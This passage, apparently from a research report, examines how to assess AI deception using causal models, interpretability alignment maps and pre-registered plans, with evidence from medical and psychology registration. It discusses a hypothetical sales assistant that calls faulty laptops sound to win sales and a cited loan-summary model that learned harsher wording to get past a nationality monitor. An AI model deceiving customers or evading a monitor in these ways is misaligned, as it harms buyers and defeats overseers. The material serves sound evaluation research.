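4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
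5. The network already gives the right answer to every input, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The proof relies on the map being unrestricted. Each input produces a distinct internal state, so the map can encode the whole input in every coordinate. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that never arises in normal use, and the map can assign that combination to an unused state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused states, because the inputs can be listed while the states form a continuum. In effect, the map computes the algorithm's answer and the network only outputs it.

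Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely meet the second assumption when their weights are still random. The third can fail in principle, since a language model may be unable to make some words its top prediction, but earlier research suggests this is rare.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. This doesn't help much in a deception assessment, because those are the algorithms people disagree about. In one account of the sales assistant, it believes what the stock record says and hides this belief from customers. In another, its belief follows the stock record when a repairer asks but defaults to "sound" when a customer asks, and it always reports what it believes. The assistant would give each person the same answer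 under either account. But it may be deceptive only under the first, where it doesn't believe what it tells the buyer of a faulty laptop. With an unrestricted map, the assessor could show a perfect match between the network and either account.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be found in practice. They compared identity maps, which select the best neurons without transforming them, with linear and non-linear maps. The non-linear maps were small invertible neural networks, and adding layers made them more powerful.

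The first test used a three-layer network that took two pairs of items and output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, the intermediate results (whether each pair matched) were easy to find in the first two layers and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where in the network the computation happens. The most powerful maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

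The second test used Pythia, a family of small language models. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model must name Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, including the 31-million and 70-million-parameter models that failed the task, and the match was perfect for untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to manage the task around step 3,000. An assessor using that map could have reported that a network with random weights contained a mechanism for working out who received the gift.

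These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but they fall short of it in another respect. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, meaning that it fits the given examples without capturing anything general. In the first test, no class of map scored much above 50% for the algorithm that copied the first item. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it was probably too small. In the second test, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names.

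### Are linear maps safe?

An assessor might respond by allowing only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify the intuition in favour of linear maps. Earlier research on probes, which are small programs trained to read a property off a network's activations, never settled a similar dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

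Linear maps have their own problem, which *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces with a thought experiment. A language model correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". An added neuron records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can now define a coordinate halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping that coordinate's value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes "is" to "are". The interchange test would therefore wrongly indicate that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

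A parasite feature is a variable that combines a direction that separates the inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that steers the output. There is a proof that an invertible linear map can always make this combination if the groups of inputs lie far enough apart, and a proof of a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found parasite features in ordinary trained models. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made gender control the verb. No researcher would propose that hypothesis, so the result is unlikely to mislead anyone. Their other example is more troubling because the hypothesis is a natural one. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, and one might guess that it has a variable for carrying the one. Rotations could not find this variable.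 The slightly more flexible map found two coordinates that seemed to contain it, because swapping one of them changed the tens digit as a carry should. But when the researchers deleted both coordinates, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model was not using them, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

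The sales assistant could produce the same illusion. Its internal state might retain the stock record even if the assistant doesn't use it to answer customers. A linear map could combine this unused information with a direction that makes the assistant say "faulty", and the assessor would then report that the assistant was hiding a belief.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a narrower version of the illusion, in which the map relies on a direction that has no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues replied that genuine representations can also overlap with such directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues instead attribute the fault to joining two causally unrelated directions. They still favour more flexible maps where simple ones fail, as long as someone checks for parasites.

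An assessor limited to linear maps will miss anything that the network stores in another form. How much this matters is uncertain. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store information this way. Other researchers point to language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as linear, since Geiger, Harding and Icard include multidimensional features.

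The safest assumption for an audit is that a linear search can support a finding of deception but cannot clear a system. A search using rotations found no carry variable in Llama, but this did not show that Llama lacked one. If a linear search finds no hidden belief about the fault, and the behavioural evidence doesn't settle the question, the verdict should be "not assessable" rather than "not deceptive".

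### What the plan has to fix

Naming "belief" and "intent" in advance therefore fixes little on its own. The plan must also state the class of maps and their capacity, including how many layers a non-linear map has and how many coordinates represent each variable. In the three-layer network, scores rose as either the map or the number of coordinates grew, so an assessor who could adjust both after seeing the scores could raise or lower the result. A plan could start with linear maps, allow non-linear ones only under a stated condition, and require every score to be reported.

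The choice of layer matters for the same reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained maps at many layers and then studied the layer with the strongest effect in each model. This is sensible in research looking for a phenomenon, but in an audit it would let a critic report the strongest result from forty layers and a developer the weakest. The plan should name the layers and the positions in the text, or set aside separate data for choosing them.

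The plan must also say which interventions count. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself. Allowing only swaps between states that real inputs produce would not get around the 2025 theorem, which already applies to such swaps. A deletion test like the one on Llama also checks whether the network needs the supposed variable for its normal work. The plan should say in advance how large a drop in performance would count.

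Held-out data should differ in kind from the training data. The maps for untrained models passed a test on new sentences, but a map tested on unfamiliar names failed. The sales assistant's map should therefore be tested on products, faults and phrasings that were not in its training data.

Finally, the plan should include controls. The assessor should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and the plan should specify by how much the trained network's score must exceed the untrained copy's. This would expose a map powerful enough to find a belief in random weights. It may miss a parasite feature, which can depend on directions that appear only with training. A second control could test a variable that the system has no reason to use, such as whether the laptop's serial number is odd. If the search can find a map under which this variable appears to control the fault reports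 as strongly as the alleged belief does, the high score is not evidence of a belief.

These experiments all concerned names, sums and grammar, where researchers have a fair idea of what a correct algorithm looks like. They know much less about what one would look like for belief or intent, so an assessor has more freedom in choosing how to read the network's internals and fewer ways to notice a mistake. An assessor can avoid this problem by planning to test behaviour alone, as Ward and colleagues do, but then has no direct evidence that the causal model matches the system's own and must assume that it does.

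## What would a registered assessment plan have to specify?

Pre-registration, unlike standardization, lets each assessor choose a causal model, but the assessor has to commit to it before testing. In the laptop example, this stops an assessor from switching the reference policy from truthful reporting (Model 1) to silence (Model 2) after getting a verdict of "deceptive". The assessor could still choose silence at the outset.

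This gap is wider than in a drug trial, because a company that registers a trial plan can't calculate whether the drug will work. The shop can calculate the verdict under Model 2 from its sales figures, because silence earns as much as saying "sound". Under Model 4, which separates the writer of the messages from the scorer, the diagram alone is enough to clear the assistant. A developer could register either model, follow the plan exactly and get the verdict it wanted.

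A standardized variable set would remove some of these choices. For example, a standard for assessing sales assistants might fix the variables as the laptop's condition, the stock record, the message, the purchase and the assistant's earnings from sales. This would rule out Model 3, which needs a variable for the factory test, and Model 4, which needs one for the scorer's prediction. It would still allow Model 2, which differs from Model 1 only in its reference policy, so a useful standard would have to cover reference policies too.

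Even then, assessors would choose their own prompts, the number of conversations and the rule for deciding whether a message says a laptop is sound. No single body could settle these details in advance for every product, so assessors would have to register them. The two remedies work best together, with a standard for the causal choices and registration for the rest.

### Two existing templates

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is one of the existing templates for registering tests of AI systems. It divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, writing a project plan, collecting data, analysing the data, and drawing conclusions. After choosing its methods and deciding how to analyse the results, the team submits its plan to a time-stamped repository, where others can comment on it (step 3.2). At step 6.4, the team writes the final report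 and explains any deviations from the plan. Carro and colleagues think the template will be most useful to small and medium-sized teams that lack an established way of testing, but they also intend it for outside evaluators and oversight bodies. One of their worked examples is a customer service agent.

Two of the steps in between leave room for motivated choices. Pilot tests come at step 4.1, after registration, and the team may change the protocol if the tests reveal problems. At step 5.1, the team takes a first look at the data and may adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. These changes are sensible for a team that wants to learn about its own product. But in a deception assessment, the assessor could see at step 5.1 that choosing truthful reporting leads to an unwelcome verdict, and choose silence instead. The final report would have to disclose the change, but the verdict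 would still depend on the second choice.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a more detailed template for behavioural experiments on language models. The researcher records the exact model version, the sampling settings, the limits on length and retries, and the full text of every prompt. If another language model grades the answers, the plan also includes that model's version and prompt. The researcher separates confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns to test later. Each confirmatory analysis needs a main outcome, a statistical test and a decision rule, and the plan needs a rule for handling refusals and malformed answers.

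Researchers using Vaccaro's template also disclose how many prompts they tried before registration, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses, and they confirm that data collection has not begun. They can still adapt the design later if they register the rule for doing so. For example, a researcher could commit to adding 500 tokens (words or word fragments) of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to using harder questions if it is above 90%.

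Judging by their published descriptions, neither template covers causal models. The steps in PREP-Eval concern methods, metrics and estimators. Vaccaro lists about thirty choices that a researcher could manipulate, from the model family to the treatment of outliers, and the closest to a causal variable is the definition of the outcome. Leaving out a causal model is reasonable in a general template, because many tests only measure how often something happens. But a deception verdict also depends on what would have happened otherwise. An assessor could complete either template and still choose any of the four laptop models afterwards.

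### Which variables are admissible?

The missing part starts with the variables. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that matter either as a means of influence for an agent or for their own sake. They also list several requirements, one of which they take from Halpern and Hitchcock. In the laptop case, each requirement rules out a different mistake:

- **Measurable.** The assessor must explain how to find out the variable's value. "The customer trusts the assistant" fails until someone defines what counts as trust.
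- **Open to intervention.** The assessor must explain how to set the variable from outside. Editing the stock record is easy. Kenton and colleagues extend this requirement to the rule behind each variable, so the assessor also needs a way to change how customers respond to messages.
- **Exhaustive.** The values must cover every possible outcome. A message variable with only the values "sound" and "faulty" fails, because the assistant might mention neither.
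- **Mutually exclusive.** No two values may occur together. "Calls the laptop sound" and "mentions the factory test" cannot be two values of one variable, because a message can do both.
- **Logically independent.** No value of one variable may rule out a value of another. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, one variable is whether Martha says "hello" and another is whether she says "hello" loudly. Nobody can set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". Similarly, "mentions the fault" and "mentions the fault clearly" should become one variable with three values.

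Breaking these rules can change a verdict. In the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, a modeller might use one variable for whose rock hits it. That variable can't represent cases where both rocks hit or neither does, and Halpern and Hitchcock show that with it, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause of the bottle shattering.

Events at different times also need separate variables. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. If the model has a single variable for "forest fire", a fire both prevents the trip and results from it, and the equations have no solution. An assessor of the sales assistant should likewise use separate variables for the customer's beliefs before and after the message.

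These requirements exclude bad variable sets but do not narrow the choice to one, and all four laptop models could satisfy them. Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest continuing to add variables to see whether the verdict about a cause stabilizes. If the verdict keeps changing, an opponent has good grounds to challenge any one of the models, but if it stops changing after some point, there is strong reason to accept the model reached there.

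They suspect that adding a variable changes the verdict only if it creates a new path through the diagram, though they leave the exact conditions to future research. Adding "the customer reads the message" between the message and the purchase creates no new path, but adding the engineers who fit the scorer does, because they link purchases to the writer's utility and Model 4 has no such link. An assessor could therefore list the variables left out of the model and explain why none of them would create a new path.

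### From variables to a verdict

The assessor must also name the recipient, because one message can reach several people who know different things. The shop's manager, for example, might read the same message in a log and already know about the fault. An automatic procedure may not find the recipient reliably. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for discovering agents treats a human and a robot as one agent when they share a utility, so it would find no separate recipient to deceive.

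A rule should determine the target proposition. For example, the rule could require that the system stated the proposition or that most recipients inferred it from the system's message. A developer who preferred "this laptop passed its factory test" as the target would then need evidence that customers drew that conclusion. The rule would also stop a critic from testing an honest assistant on battery life if the assistant had never mentioned the battery and few customers had inferred anything about it.

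Reference policies need a justification too. Halpern and Hitchcock face a related problem when they decide which alternatives to the actual events are normal enough to consider. They warn that a modeller who is free to rank the alternatives can make any causal claim come out false. But they point to norms that exist outside the model, such as what usually happens, what people consider moral, what an institution's rules require and how a part is supposed to work. An assessor could use these norms to justify a reference policy. For example, if the law requires shops to disclose known faults, truthful reporting is a more natural comparison than silence, which would break the law.

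The plan should specify a level of abstraction that fits the question. For example, an assessor who asks whether a product deceives its customers should describe the whole product. If the assessor also searches the network's internals, the plan needs to specify the limits on alignment maps and the controls that such a search requires.

The assessor has to specify whether the system knows about each admissible intervention. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy, when it can still adapt, from interventions made afterwards, when it can't. Suppose the assessor guarantees every sale without telling the assistant. The assistant has no reason to change its message, so an accurate report that the guarantee made no difference would not be evidence about intent.

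The plan also needs a decision rule and conditions for returning a verdict of "not assessable". Without those conditions, an assessor could use that verdict to avoid reporting an unwelcome result. It would also help to distinguish cases where the evidence was ambiguous from cases where the developer withheld it, since a developer might prefer no verdict to a bad one.

Finally, the plan must set rules for deviations. Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers disclose and justify, and admits that following a plan strictly can force people to report analyses they later recognise as poor. The causal choices need a stricter rule, because changing one of them can reverse the verdict. If the assessor changes the variables, recipient, proposition, reference policy or abstraction level after testing has begun, the new analysis should count as exploratory, and the assessor should still report the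 verdict under the original plan.

### A specimen plan for the sales assistant

A plan for the laptop assistant might look like this. The thresholds are invented, and a real assessor would have to justify them.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| System | One dated version of the product as customers use it, with its hidden instructions, filters and sampling rule, and the full text of every test prompt |
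| Variables and values | Laptop: sound or faulty, by a technician's test. Stock record: sound, faulty or blank. Message: calls the laptop sound, faulty, neither or both. Customer: buys or does not buy. Utility: 1 per sale |
| Recipient and proposition | The customer; "this laptop is sound" |
| Reference policy | Telling the customer what the stock record shows. The assessor also reports the result for silence, but it does not affect the verdict |
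| Abstraction level | The whole product, with no search of the network's internals |
| Admissible interventions | Editing the stock record; adding one of two registered sentences about what the customer wants |
| Decision rule | "Deceptive" if the tests of customer belief, system belief and intention all succeed; "not deceptive" if any of them clearly fails |
| Not assessable | The assistant reports recorded faults to repair staff less than 95% of the time, the developer withholds information, or the intention test is inconclusive |
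| Deviations | The assessor may replace a failed conversation with the next one on a registered list. Any change to the causal choices makes the new analysis exploratory |

To test what customers believe, the assessor recruits volunteers and compares how often three groups buy the laptop. The first group sees only the assistant's message, the second also sees a technician's report that the laptop is sound, and the third instead sees a report that it is faulty along with the message. If the first group buys about as often as the second and much more often than the third, its members act as though they believed the laptop was sound. To test what the assistant believes, the assessor edits the stock record. If the assistant tells customers the laptop is sound whatever the record shows, it does not count as believing the claim.

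Intention is harder to test, because the obvious method could miss it. That method is to tell the assistant that the sale is guaranteed and see whether it becomes truthful. An assistant driven only by sales would then earn 1 whatever it said, so it would have no reason to change its message.

The plan therefore uses two other sentences. One tells the assistant that the customer wants only faulty laptops, for spare parts. The other tells it that the customer wants only laptops in perfect order. Both sentences draw attention to the laptop's condition, but only with the first does calling the laptop "sound" make a sale less likely. If the assistant calls a faulty laptop "sound" for the perfect-order customer but admits the fault to the parts buyer, the prospect of a sale is the likely reason. If it had only needed a reminder to check the record, it would admit the fault to both customers.

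The assessor runs 1,000 conversations about faulty laptops with each sentence and measures how much more often the assistant says "sound" to the perfect-order customer. The test succeeds if the whole 95% confidence interval for this difference is above 10 percentage points, and it fails if the whole interval is below 10. With this many conversations, the interval extends at most about 4.4 points on either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference between about 5.6 and 14.4 points could be inconclusive.

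Suppose the assistant says "sound" to 96% of perfect-order customers and 31% of parts buyers. This 65-point difference is strong evidence that sales drive the message. The assessor can then apply the intention inequality with sales as the utility, and it holds as in Model 1. If the two belief tests also succeed, the verdict is "deceptive" for the one conversation in five that concerns a faulty laptop. The result with silence as the reference policy would still show no intent, so readers could see that the verdict depended on the choice of policy and judge the assessor's reason for it.

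The plan would not detect a fixed habit of saying "sound" that the assistant might have learned in training because saying it increased sales. The finished assistant would say "sound" to both kinds of customer and pass the assessment. To catch this, the assessor would have to retrain the assistant with customers who respond differently, which usually only the developer could make possible.

### Can a precise plan measure the wrong thing?

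An assessor can fix every detail in advance and still measure something other than deception. Smith and colleagues argue that labeling an example as strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current language models the facts may not determine whether those claims are true.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide the reason, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, but think only further investigation could tell. A registered plan that counted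 every such summary as deception would be precise, but it might misclassify a habit as deception.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a similar problem in two published probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a language model's activations. They tested the probes on text that was false but honest, such as sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor reciting a line. Both probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of these examples as deceptive. Error rates were lower, below 36%, when the model was translating or paraphrasing someone else's lie. Registering the probes and their thresholds in advance would not have corrected any of these errors.

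Registration can expose a poor definition to criticism before anyone has a verdict to defend, though it can't supply a valid one. It can also commit the assessor to tests that the definition might fail. In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to list two to five other explanations for the behaviour, such as role-play or confusion, and to include harmless examples that resemble the target. The perfect-order sentence in the specimen plan serves this purpose by testing whether a reminder about the laptop's condition is enough to make the assistant truthful. Smith and colleagues also recommend testing a model in closely related scenarios to see how its behaviour changes, although they doubt that existing remedies are enough.

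The assessor should also limit the verdict to what the evidence can support. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, what effects this has, and why it happens. They hold that claims about intent need evidence of why, from interventions that test rival explanations. The specimen plan could support the claim that the assistant's false statements depend on whether they help to make a sale, but it could not show that the assistant has a settled inner belief about the fault. If a client wants to know about such a belief and the facts do not settle it, adding detail to the plan will not help, and the verdict should be "not assessable".

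### Can evidence rules become a ritual?

One objection to demands like those of Gupta and colleagues is that researchers may meet them only for show. If reviewers expect several grading models, a sample of hand-scored answers and a long appendix, researchers will supply them even if no one can name an error they would catch. This work takes time away from the research question, and a long plan can make a weak assessment look careful.

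Gupta and colleagues' own audit gives some support to this worry. They found that 18% of the scenario prompts in DeceptionBench, a published set of test scenarios, lacked the facts needed to judge the answers. The benchmark's claimed 97.1% agreement with human judges had not revealed this problem.

Skipping the checks can also cause problems. Gupta and colleagues re-scored one fixed set of model answers with different grading models and cut-off rules, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That range is acceptable in an exploratory paper that reports it. But if a regulator allowed only products that scored below 5%, the choice of grader could determine whether a product was allowed. Gupta and colleagues still accept exploratory work that is labelled as such, and they think purely behavioural evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation.

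The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to its quality. The assessor should keep a check only if they can name a result that would change the verdict. The perfect-order sentence passes this test, because if the assistant admitted the fault to both kinds of customer, the verdict would change from "deceptive" to "not deceptive". Asking a second language model to re-grade a thousand messages that all read "this laptop is sound" would probably not pass.

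## Has pre-registration curbed motivated choices in medicine and social science?

Medical researchers have registered trials for more than twenty years, and psychologists and economists have registered studies for more than ten. Their studies show what happens when people who hope for a particular result have to commit to a plan. Most hope to find an effect, partly because journals prefer to publish one. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024), 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. If registration curbs motivated choices, registered studies should report fewer positive results than unregistered ones.

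### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this pattern in trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and artery disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all the trials. They included only trials costing more than $500,000 a year because nearly all of these get published, so unpublished failures could not distort the count much.

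The study covered 55 trials. None of the 30 published before 2000 had been registered in advance. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, with a named primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome, one that chance alone would rarely produce, compared with only 2 (8%) of the later trials.

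Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, which suggests why fewer of them reported success. If the researchers had been free to pick the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half the trials might have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000. An assessor who switches the target proposition from "this laptop is sound" to "this laptop passed the factory test" after seeing the verdict would be doing the same thing.

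Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline. Tougher competition from existing treatments is an unlikely one, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. The treatments were not obviously less promising either, since regulators had already approved them. But routine heart care had improved, leaving less for any treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Registration also began for all the trials at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the decline.

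The type of outcome changed too. About half of the earlier trials used an intermediate measure such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which is usually easier to improve than survival. Most of the later trials counted heart attacks, strokes or deaths. This change probably isn't the main reason a smaller share of later trials found a benefit, because the gap remains among trials that counted illness or death. In a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials of this kind found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

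Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite one comparison that found no difference between the results of registered and unregistered trials, and two that found larger effects in unregistered ones. Null results are also common in very large trials. Of the 120 such trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), only 33 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. That is about 28%, which makes the 57% before 2000 at least as unusual as the 8% afterwards.

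### Does someone need to review the plan?

Psychologists have tried a stricter form of registration called the Registered Report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains, the journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it will publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. They can make only minor changes later, with the editor's approval, but they can still add exploratory analyses. More than 300 journals now offer this format.

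*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary articles in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Fixing the plan in advance can't explain the whole difference, because journals also accept Registered Reports before seeing the results and so don't reject them for negative findings. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

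Ordinary registration, where nobody reviews the plan, looks much less effective. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched each of 193 psychology studies that had won a prize or a journal badge for registration with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature. They excluded Registered Reports. On average, 69% of results were positive in the registered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. Effects were slightly smaller in the registered studies, but the difference could easily have been chance.

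This comparison may understate the effect of registration. For the registered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. For the others, they counted nearly everything in the results section, including minor tests that were less likely to succeed, and they acknowledge that this probably lowered the success rate for those studies. Even so, the comparison is a reason to be careful with Vaccaro's statement that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. The evidence for that statement is much stronger for Registered Reports than for plans that researchers simply upload.

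Registration was associated with better preparation. The median registered study had 216 participants, compared with 116 for the median unregistered study. In 55% of the registered studies, researchers had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the unregistered studies. Sample size would matter in a deception audit too, because a developer who wants to find no deception can run a test too small to detect it.

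Wiseman and Watt's own data come from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. The field is a useful test case because the effects probably don't exist, so a positive result is probably a mistake. Since 2012, a registry at the University of Edinburgh has reviewed researchers' plans for confirmatory studies and asked them to resolve anything ambiguous. Almost every plan has needed revision. Once testing begins, nobody can change or withdraw the plan. Wiseman and Watt found that 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies were supported, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals. They conclude that study registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve substantial scrutiny and transparency.

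There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. Watt helped to found the registry. The registered group also includes unpublished results that researchers reported to the registry, while the comparison group includes only published papers, so journals' preference for positive results could explain part of the gap. Even 16% is about three times the 5% expected from chance alone at the usual threshold. Wiseman and Watt point out that registration doesn't fix other faults, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up ordinary sensory cues.

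These studies support reviewing the plan before testing, though none isolates the effect of that review. It doesn't seem to make research much less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports as much more rigorous than comparable ordinary papers and no less novel or creative.

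### How much detail is enough?

Economics offers a test of whether more detailed pre-registration makes a difference, because the American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information. Researchers may attach a full analysis plan, but about half do not. For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised experiments in leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of these studies before the experiment ended, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

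"P-hacking" means trying different analyses until a result becomes statistically significant. If researchers do this often, too many results should fall just above the threshold for significance and too few just below it. Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone made almost no difference. Among results close to the 5% threshold, the share that were significant was only about 2 percentage points lower in registered studies, well within the range of chance. Among the registered studies, however, this share was about 10 points lower where the researchers had supplied an analysis plan.

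The evidence that detailed plans work is not conclusive. The difference disappeared at the 10% threshold, and when Brodeur and colleagues added the unregistered studies back to the comparison, the studies with plans did not do significantly better than those. The economists who registered without a plan may just have done unusually badly. Brodeur and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory and warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, because people who write plans only to comply may write worse ones.

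Brodeur and colleagues also checked how specific the registrations were. Some named an outcome as broad as "health outcomes" rather than something specific like "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the published estimates in registered studies used an outcome that was not in the registration. The share that did match was a little higher for vague registrations (74%) than for specific ones (68%), presumably because almost anything counts as a health outcome. They did not find clear evidence that specific wording reduced p-hacking, but specific wording does make departures visible. An assessor who registers "customer welfare" can later measure satisfaction, refunds or money lost without deviating from the registration.

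### What happens when people depart from the plan

A detailed plan only helps if someone compares it with the final report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked whether each article reported the outcomes that the researchers had specified before the trial began. A change counted as correct reporting if the article disclosed it.

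Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that these were new. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge anyone's motives, and some of the changes may have been harmless. But an earlier review they cite found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials checked for this.

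All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that these trials had broken. Goldacre and colleagues sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took 150 days on average.

The editors' replies help explain why. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", although the guidelines allow changes that authors disclose. Those at *JAMA* regarded errors in the registry as the responsibility of the people who run it. Those at *The New England Journal* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. For one trial, they found three different sets of planned outcomes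 from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol. For another, the editors mistook the fourth week of treatment for the fourth week after treatment ended.

Psychologists have much the same problem. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first articles to receive a registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. In the remaining 27 studies, the researchers followed the plan completely in only 2, disclosed every deviation in 1, and failed to fully disclose at least one deviation in 24. The most common undisclosed changes concerned the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding participants.

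These figures don't measure dishonesty. One deviation was a sample of 81 children instead of 80, because someone recruited an extra child by mistake. The researchers reported it. But larger comparisons find changes that matter more. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 registrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, more than half added a new one, and 18% changed the predicted direction of an effect.

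Pre-registration seems to work better for variables than for the rest of a study plan. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues checked 300 psychology studies for how precisely researchers had registered each part of their plan and how closely they followed it. Variable definitions did best on both measures. Van den Akker and colleagues found most inconsistencies in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fix a set of variables in advance, but it suggests that a reviewer should look hardest at the equations, the thresholds and the list of conversations the assessor excluded.

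Disclosure can work well. In their comparison of 193 pairs of studies, van den Akker and colleagues had planned to include hypotheses that predicted no effect. They later left these hypotheses out because they decided that including them was unfair to the registered studies. They disclosed and explained the change, and reported the analysis both ways, which showed that the change made almost no difference. An assessor who comes to regret a registered reference policy could likewise disclose the change, explain it and report the results under both policies.

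### Standard outcomes in medicine

Medicine has also tried the stricter remedy of using the same variables in every study. A core outcome set lists the outcomes that every trial of treatments for a given condition should measure and report, though researchers can add others. The COMET Initiative, which began in 2010, keeps a database of these sets and promotes methods for developing them.

Developers usually begin by collecting outcomes from earlier trials and from interviews with patients. Patients, clinicians and researchers then rate the importance of each outcome in a survey with several rounds. Between rounds, they see how others voted and can change their ratings. The final list is settled at a meeting. The developers then choose an instrument for measuring each outcome, because naming an outcome such as pain doesn't specify how to measure it.

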